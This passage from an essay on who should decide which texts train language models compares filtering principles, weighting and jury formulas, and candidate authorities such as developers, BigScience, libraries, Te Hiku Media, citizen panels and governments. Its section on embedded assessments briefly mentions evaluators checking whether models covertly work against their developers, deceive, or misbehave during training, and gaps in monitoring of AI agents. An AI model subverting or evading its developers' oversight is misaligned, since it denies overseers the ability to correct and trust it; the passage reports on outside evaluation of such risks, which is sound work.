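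Young proves that the process must stop, because a finite corpus can't shrink forever. That is a weak guarantee, since it also holds for a filter that deletes everything. Young also gives a lower limit on how much useful text survives:

useful share kept ≥ 1 − harmful share removed × (texts both harmful and useful ÷ useful texts)

This can't hold for every corpus, although Young claims it does. If a corpus contains 1,000 useful texts, 50 of which are also harmful, and a filter deletes the whole corpus, the formula implies that at least 95% of the useful texts survive, when none do.

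More seriously, the procedure entrenches the first model's judgement. It only removes documents, so a page that the first model deletes by mistake never returns. Young expects a model trained on clean text to recognise harmful text because it looks unusual, but a rare dialect looks unusual too. If the first model misclassified the dialect as abuse and deleted most of it, the rest would look even more unusual to later models. Young acknowledges that the process guarantees a corpus consistent with the model's own judgement, which may not match human values. A developer could rescore the original corpus in every round so that pages could return, but then the process might never settle on a final corpus.

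### One thread, nine decisions

Suppose twelve people discuss high blood pressure on a public forum, in African American English. They greet each other with a slur that many Black Americans have reclaimed. Several give sound advice, such as cutting down on salt and continuing to take the tablets even when feeling well. One falsely says that drinking vinegar can replace the tablets, and nobody corrects him.

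| Principle | What to do with the thread | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Keep it if the tests cover health or this dialect; otherwise give it little weight | Only tested abilities count |
| Accuracy | Label the vinegar claim or cut that post | The other advice is true |
| Representation | Keep it and perhaps repeat it | Web corpora contain little of this dialect |
| Plurality | Keep it, with no protection for the vinegar claim | The claim is not a reasonable view |
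| Preventing harm | Label or cut the vinegar post; keep the rest | The claim could injure someone; the greetings abuse nobody |
| Consent | Leave it out unless the posters agree | Posting in public is not agreeing to training |
| Taking everything | Keep it unchanged | The crawler found it |
| A tested property | Wait for a test on many such threads | One thread proves nothing |
| Repeated self-filtering | Follow the first model's score | No later model can restore it |

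Apart from consent, most of these principles would let a careful reader keep most of the thread. C4's word list, which was meant to prevent harm, would drop all of it because of the greeting. A quality classifier might also give it a low score, since informal talk in a dialect doesn't read much like an encyclopedia.

### Removing, labelling and weighting

A developer can act on part of a text instead of the whole document. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and others on toxic output from small models. Dropping the tenth of documents that seemed to contribute most to toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Dropping half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers then penalised the model for learning from about 2% of the tokens, chosen from toxic passages. This cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth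 of its former level in models of up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency. Scores for whole documents had been misleading partly because an isolated word could make a harmless text look toxic.

A similar method could suppress the slur in the blood pressure thread and leave the medical advice, but it would also remove part of how the people there talk to each other.

The developer could keep every word of the text and attach a label saying that vinegar can't replace blood pressure tablets, so that the model learns the correction along with the claim. However, finding the error takes medical knowledge, and labels reflect the categories of the people who write them. Jo and Gebru point out that the US census offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890. People who speak the dialect could write some of the labels themselves, as Mukurtu's users do.

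Weighting changes how often a text appears in training. In a gentler version of Young's procedure, the model compares documents in pairs, and each document's weight is multiplied by the share of comparisons it wins. If the thread won 40% of its comparisons in every round and a typical page won 60%, after five rounds the thread's weight relative to that page would fall to (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁵, or about 13% of its original value. Repeatedly applying a mild preference therefore comes close to removing a text, although a later model could raise the weight again. Raising the thread's weight to strengthen the dialect would also repeat the vinegar claim more often.

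### Which conflicts a clearer rule can settle

Some of these conflicts come from crude rules. A developer could replace the word list with a rule that removes text using slurs to attack people, and ask speakers of the dialect to check a sample of what it removes. That would settle most of the conflict between preventing harm and representation in this thread. Judging single claims instead of whole pages would settle most of the conflict between accuracy and representation. Goldberg's dispute with his opponents largely disappears once a developer states what the corpus is for, since a linguist and a company building a customer service assistant can reasonably want different texts.

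Other conflicts would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. If the developer requires consent, the corpus will probably contain even less of the dialect, and no experiment can show whether consent or including the dialect matters more. Matlin and colleagues say that a text's usefulness never gives anyone permission to train on it. On this view, no amount of benefit can outweigh a lack of consent, and a developer who accepts it has chosen to put consent first.

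Asking a group of people to decide doesn't remove the need for such choices. Sorensen and colleagues describe evaluating a model's answers with a jury whose members each give a score. The same arithmetic works for texts. Here are invented scores out of ten for the thread:

| Option | Dialect speaker | Health researcher | Reader hurt by the slur | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep unchanged | 9 | 9 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 |
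| Keep with a label | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Drop | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3.7 | 2 |

The average favours keeping the thread unchanged, while a rule that protects the least satisfied juror favours the label. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that covers both rules and everything between them:

result = (average of each score^(1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low scores count for more, until only the lowest matters. (At exactly 1, the formula instead multiplies the scores and takes the root.) With these scores, the preferred option changes from keeping the thread unchanged to labelling it at some α between 0.2 and 0.3, and a developer can't work out from the thread which value to use.

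The choice of jurors matters as much. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) says that developers should state how a model ought to respond to disagreement and whose judgements define success, whether a whole population's, a country's or a smaller group's. A jury of only dialect speakers might never hear from the reader whom the slur hurts, and a national jury might include no dialect speakers. Somebody with recognised authority has to choose the jury and the formula. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) warns that methods for instilling good values in a model can also instil bad ones, and calls for disclosure of such training and for several stakeholder groups to help choose the values.

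## Who should hold the authority to choose?

Curation authority is the recognised power to decide which texts enter a corpus and the duty to answer for the decision. Whoever appoints a jury to judge training texts needs this authority. Developers already have the power, but few outsiders can make them answer for how they use it. Libraries, language communities, citizen panels, authors and governments could each take over part of that power, and most of them have already tried something similar.

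### Five tests

Five questions help to compare the candidates:

- Competence: can the people choosing predict what a rule will remove, and what that will do to a model?
- Legitimacy: do the people affected have a reason to accept that these choosers may decide?
- Openness to challenge: can an outsider learn of a decision, object to it, and get a reasoned reply from someone able to change it?
- Resistance to capture: how hard is it for an owner, a funder, a government or a pressure group to bend the choice to its own ends?
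- Workability: can the process handle trillions of tokens in time for a training run?

At that scale, whoever has the authority must decide on rules, sources and weights, and then check samples. If people judge 1,000 random pages that a rule removed, their estimate of the share removed wrongly will usually be within about three percentage points of the true figure, whether the rule removed a million pages or a billion. Random samples work badly for small groups, though. African American English makes up 0.07% of C4's documents, so 1,000 random documents would on average include fewer than one in that dialect. The checkers would have to look for such pages separately.

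The tests can also conflict. The people who understand filters best mostly work for companies that profit from models. Campaigners can use a complaints procedure that is open to everyone, as American school districts found with complaints about books.

### Developers and outside assessors

Developers do best on competence and workability, since they can train trial models to see what a filter does. But authors and users had no part in appointing them, and a company's owner can overrule its researchers. One remedy is to let the company choose and have outsiders check its choices.

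In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting independent evaluators work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment and compares it to the on-site inspection of banks, nuclear plants and meat producers. In a first trial in March, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents.

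Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the broader, employee-like access that METR began receiving in October. Six METR employees now work on site, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Transluce's account.

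| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Training material it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether training encouraged such subversion, and whether OpenAI would notice it | "Relevant training data" |
| METR | Bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Records of the model's attempts at tasks in that run |
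| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults | Transcripts of earlier training runs |
| Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training | None listed |

So the access includes training data, at least for Apollo Research, but the assessors will use it to study safety. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, and none of the published plans includes finding out whose writing a quality classifier dropped. Charnock and colleagues recommend that every embedded assessment cover at least three areas: how a company monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. Text selection is not one of them, although it may affect alignment.

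In its first long study at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Over eleven weeks it held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. It would probably give the same reason for redacting details of the mixture of texts in a corpus.

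OpenAI also keeps a good deal of control. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce accepts no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

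In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

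Funding may be a harder problem. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluators. An assessor that depends on a developer for business has a reason to be lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

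Assessors could still audit the choice of texts if developers gave them a specific claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around such claims. A developer might claim that none of its filters removes one dialect of English more than twice as often as another. An assessor with the text from before and after filtering could test that, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, and publish the ratios without revealing the mixture. If the claim proved false, the company would still decide what to do about it.

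### BigScience

The BigScience project let speakers of many languages help choose the texts used to train its model, BLOOM. More than a thousand people took part in the year-long collaboration. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the training corpus was built.

BigScience held events with regional groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages, and participants listed 252 sources in a shared catalogue and proposed 456 websites. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022) explains that speakers of each language used a specially built tool to test filters and set the thresholds, so that the project would not rely on assumptions that hold only for English or other European languages. About 62% of ROOTS came from sources that participants had selected, a share that includes program code. The other 38% came from filtered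 Common Crawl data.

Many of the websites participants suggested did not make it into the corpus. The catalogue and the proposals together gave 614 web domains, and the team took their pages from Common Crawl's archive, not from the sites themselves. It found nothing there for 48 domains and no usable web pages for another 27. The team then removed duplicates and low-quality pages, and dropped any domain left with less than 2 megabytes of text. That left 147 datasets. A minimum size saves effort, but it could easily exclude a website in a language that people seldom write.

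The choice of languages in ROOTS depended mainly on who volunteered. The corpus covers 46 natural languages, but those classed as African supplied only 0.4 gigabytes of text, compared with 1,322 gigabytes for those classed as Eurasian. Jernite, Pai and colleagues say that the corpus mostly contains the privileged varieties of each language, because those have the most digitised text.

BigScience also planned a permanent body to look after the data. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, divide the work among six roles:

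| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share their texts |
| Providers, such as newspapers or archives | Supply texts and set conditions on their use |
| Hosts in each region | Store the texts, control access and handle requests for removal |
| Modelers | Train models under contract |
| Helpers, such as lawyers and advocacy groups | Advise on rights and on the people affected |
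| Data Stewardship Organization | Brings the others together and supplies standard licences |

Under the plan, hosts would have to pass on a supplier's conditions, such as a newspaper's limit to research use, to anyone training a model. Hosts would lend data without letting modelers copy it further, and modelers might have to fetch a fresh version after a set period so that deletions eventually reached every copy. The plan puts hosts close to the people who supply the texts, so that both understand the same laws and customs.

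The governance plan by Jernite and colleagues would make it much easier to get a text out of a corpus than to get one in. It deliberately separates governance, which deals with access and control, from the selection of texts. A host may decline a provider's data, and the plan describes no appeal.

BigScience selected the texts but apparently never completed the permanent body, which its members were still building in June 2022. Laurençon and colleagues released a large part of ROOTS through Hugging Face, not through a network of regional hosts, to users who agreed to the project's ethical charter.

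BigScience does well on legitimacy, because many of the people who chose the texts spoke the languages concerned, and the published record lets others criticise their choices. But the volunteers spent a great deal of time producing its corpus, ROOTS, which has 1.6 terabytes of text. That is perhaps a fifteenth of what Olmo 3 processed in pretraining (counting four bytes per token), and a commercial developer would want to repeat the selection process for every new model.

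### Libraries

Libraries already have a public purpose and staff trained in selection, and some have begun to supply or build corpora. The National Library of Sweden trained a Swedish-language model in 2020 partly on books, newspapers and government publications. In 2025 Harvard's library released about 983,000 public-domain books, or 242 billion tokens. That is only about 4% of the amount of text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

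Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) combined many such collections in *Common Corpus*, which has about two trillion tokens, all out of copyright or under an open licence. It includes about 2 million books from the Internet Archive and 50,000 Dutch books and periodicals from Delpher, a digital archive. If no established heritage institution had vouched for a work's legal status, the team checked it using criteria such as when the author lived and when the work was published. The team took cultural works only from institutions in the United States and the European Union.

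A rule that admits only texts that are free to use is easy to state, and breaches are easy to point out, since anyone can identify a book whose copyright has not expired. It is a less satisfactory way to choose what a model should learn from. Copyright commonly lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so most books that are free to use are old, and many express eighteenth- and nineteenth-century attitudes. Common Corpus therefore also filters for toxicity, which requires the kind of judgement about content that a rule based on rights avoids.

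Librarians know more about sources than about how a classifier affects a model, although the National Library of Norway tested this by training its own models. Public libraries in a democracy have a good claim to legitimacy because elected bodies usually fund them and appoint their boards. But those bodies can also interfere, as officials in Llano County did.

### Communities that govern their own language

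Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, holds a large collection of Māori speech. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language. Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian of the data, not the owner, and its licence is meant to ensure that Māori benefit from any use. Jernite and colleagues cite a Māori data licence as an example of terms a community might want to write for itself.

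Te Hiku knows the language and the speakers, and the people who gave it recordings of their voices had a reason to trust it. But it controls only the recordings it holds. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on audio from the web, including more than 1,300 hours OpenAI had labelled as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected publicly, but their licence gave them no authority over recordings from elsewhere.

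The model is also hard to copy where no organisation represents a community. Nobody can sign a licence on behalf of everyone who writes African American English or Lombard. An organisation that does claim to speak for a community may leave out some of its members, who also need a way to object.

### Panels of citizens

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They asked about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used the online platform Polis to cast 38,252 votes on statements and add 1,127 of their own. Staff removed duplicates and irrelevant entries, turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, and fine-tuned a small version of Claude on it.

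About half of the public's constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The resulting model did about as well as the standard model in language and mathematics, had similar political leanings, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on respecting disability rights to Claude 3's constitution.

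The panel had a real but modest influence. Staff recruited the participants, moderated their statements and wrote the final wording, and the company was free to ignore the result. The panel also set rules only for a model's answers, not for the texts the model learned from.

A panel would find it harder to choose training texts than to decide how a chatbot should behave, because most people have a view on whether a chatbot should be impartial but few could say where to set a classifier's threshold. Members would need to see examples of pages that a rule keeps and removes, figures on how it affects different groups, and results from small models trained with and without it. A random panel of 1,000 would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so the organisers would have to recruit more of them or require agreement across groups. The developer should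 say in advance what it will do with the panel's answer.

The reading would be manageable. If 100 members each judged 200 pages, they could cover a sample of 1,000 pages for each of 20 rules. The two linguistics students who judged filtered sentences agreed only moderately, so having three people read each page would be safer, but the members could then cover only six rules.

### Authors

Authors have the strongest claim over their own texts, and they don't need to know how models work to refuse to have those texts used. But they have little influence over the corpus as a whole. An author can sometimes withdraw a text but can't demand that a developer include one, and many individual refusals together produce a selection that nobody planned.

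Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Longpre and others that websites' terms of service already restrict crawling for 45% of the text in C4. About 5% was fully off limits to crawlers, and a disproportionate share of that came from the best-maintained sources. Website owners write these terms, so people who post on a forum may have as little say in whether its owner refuses crawlers as in whether the owner sells their posts.

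Complaints also fall most heavily on developers who are open about their data, because rights-holders can't complain about a text in a secret corpus until they learn it is there. The maker of GEITje, an open Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about a collection of Dutch text in its training data.

### Governments

Of the candidates, only a government can compel developers to act, and an elected one can claim to represent the public. But a government that sets the criteria for texts gains influence over what its citizens read in models' answers, including answers about the government itself. China's standard for training data gives its government this influence.

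Governments can more safely regulate how developers choose texts than which texts they choose. A law could require large developers to record their rules, let auditors test them and answer objections by a deadline, without naming any opinion that a corpus must contain or leave out. Officials would still have some power over content, since they could appoint a sympathetic auditor or decide which groups the audit must cover. Courts and a published method would help limit that power. Some bans on content would remain, such as those on sexual images and descriptions of real children, but a legislature can define these narrowly.

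### The case for dividing the power

The candidates have different weaknesses, so a combination might do better than any one alone. Choosing texts divides fairly naturally into four jobs.

| Job | Who might do it | Why | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | A citizens' panel with extra members from affected communities | It has a better claim than a company to speak for the public | Its criteria may be too vague to apply |
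| Apply them | Developers, or libraries for their own collections | They have the skills and the computing power | They may interpret the criteria to suit themselves |
| Audit the results | Outside assessors with the text from before and after filtering | They can check without making the corpus public | They may depend on the developer for work |
| Hear appeals | A small tribunal with no stake in the corpus | A person whose writing disappeared gets an answer from someone else | Organised groups may flood it with cases |

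C4's word list shows how this might work. The panel could ask for a corpus that excludes pornography but keeps ordinary writing in every dialect of English. The developer would choose the method, such as a word list or a classifier. If it chose C4's list, an auditor would find that the list removes African American English far more often than White-aligned English. If the developer kept the list anyway, the owner of a health forum it excluded could appeal, and the tribunal could order a different rule for the next corpus without having to rule on billions of individual pages.

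For decades, public libraries have used a simpler version of the four-part scheme, in which a board both adopts the selection policy and hears final appeals. The full scheme adds an independent audit and assigns appeals to people who did not write the criteria. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to a company's board and, if that fails, to a government body.

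The scheme would be slow, and developers release new models every few months, so a successful appeal might come too late to change the corpus in question. Dividing the work can also make it easier for a developer to blame the panel's criteria and for the panel to blame the developer's filter. A record of who decided each rule would reduce that problem.

Dividing power would also mean little if the developer paid everyone involved. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else choose the assessors. American national banks already pay fees to the agency that examines them, but its examiners have not always been strict.

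### The case for many corpora

Another view is that no single process, however fair, should govern the choice. If many groups build corpora to different standards, one group's mistake or prejudice does not reach every model, and a writer's work that one filter drops may get into another corpus. A single official process would also be an attractive target, since anyone who gained control of it would influence every model.

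Corpora can differ a great deal. The Common Corpus team compared its corpus with FineWeb's 1,000 largest web domains and found that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. A developer who dislikes the values implicit in web filters can train on Common Corpus instead, or combine it with FineWeb.

Having many corpora doesn't guarantee variety. Suppose ten developers each have a 90% chance of dropping a certain page. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one keeps it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If all ten use the same classifier, the chance is 10%. Most developers' decisions are less independent than their number suggests, because they start from Common Crawl and reuse each other's filters. Ceron and colleagues found the same political leaning even in corpora built with different methods.

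Competition between models also does little to hold developers to account for their corpora. People choose a model for its price or its skill at coding, and usually can't find out what texts it learned from. Someone whose dialect is missing from the best model's corpus gains little if a much weaker model's corpus includes it. Public money could pay for corpora that companies have little reason to build, such as those of libraries and small language communities.

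Competing corpora protect pluralism only if their builders are free to set different criteria, so it would be a mistake to have a single national panel set them for every developer. Audits and appeals could still be standardized. If every developer used the same method to report how often each filter removes text in each dialect, readers could compare the results. With a common appeals procedure, a writer with a complaint would not have to learn a new one for each company.
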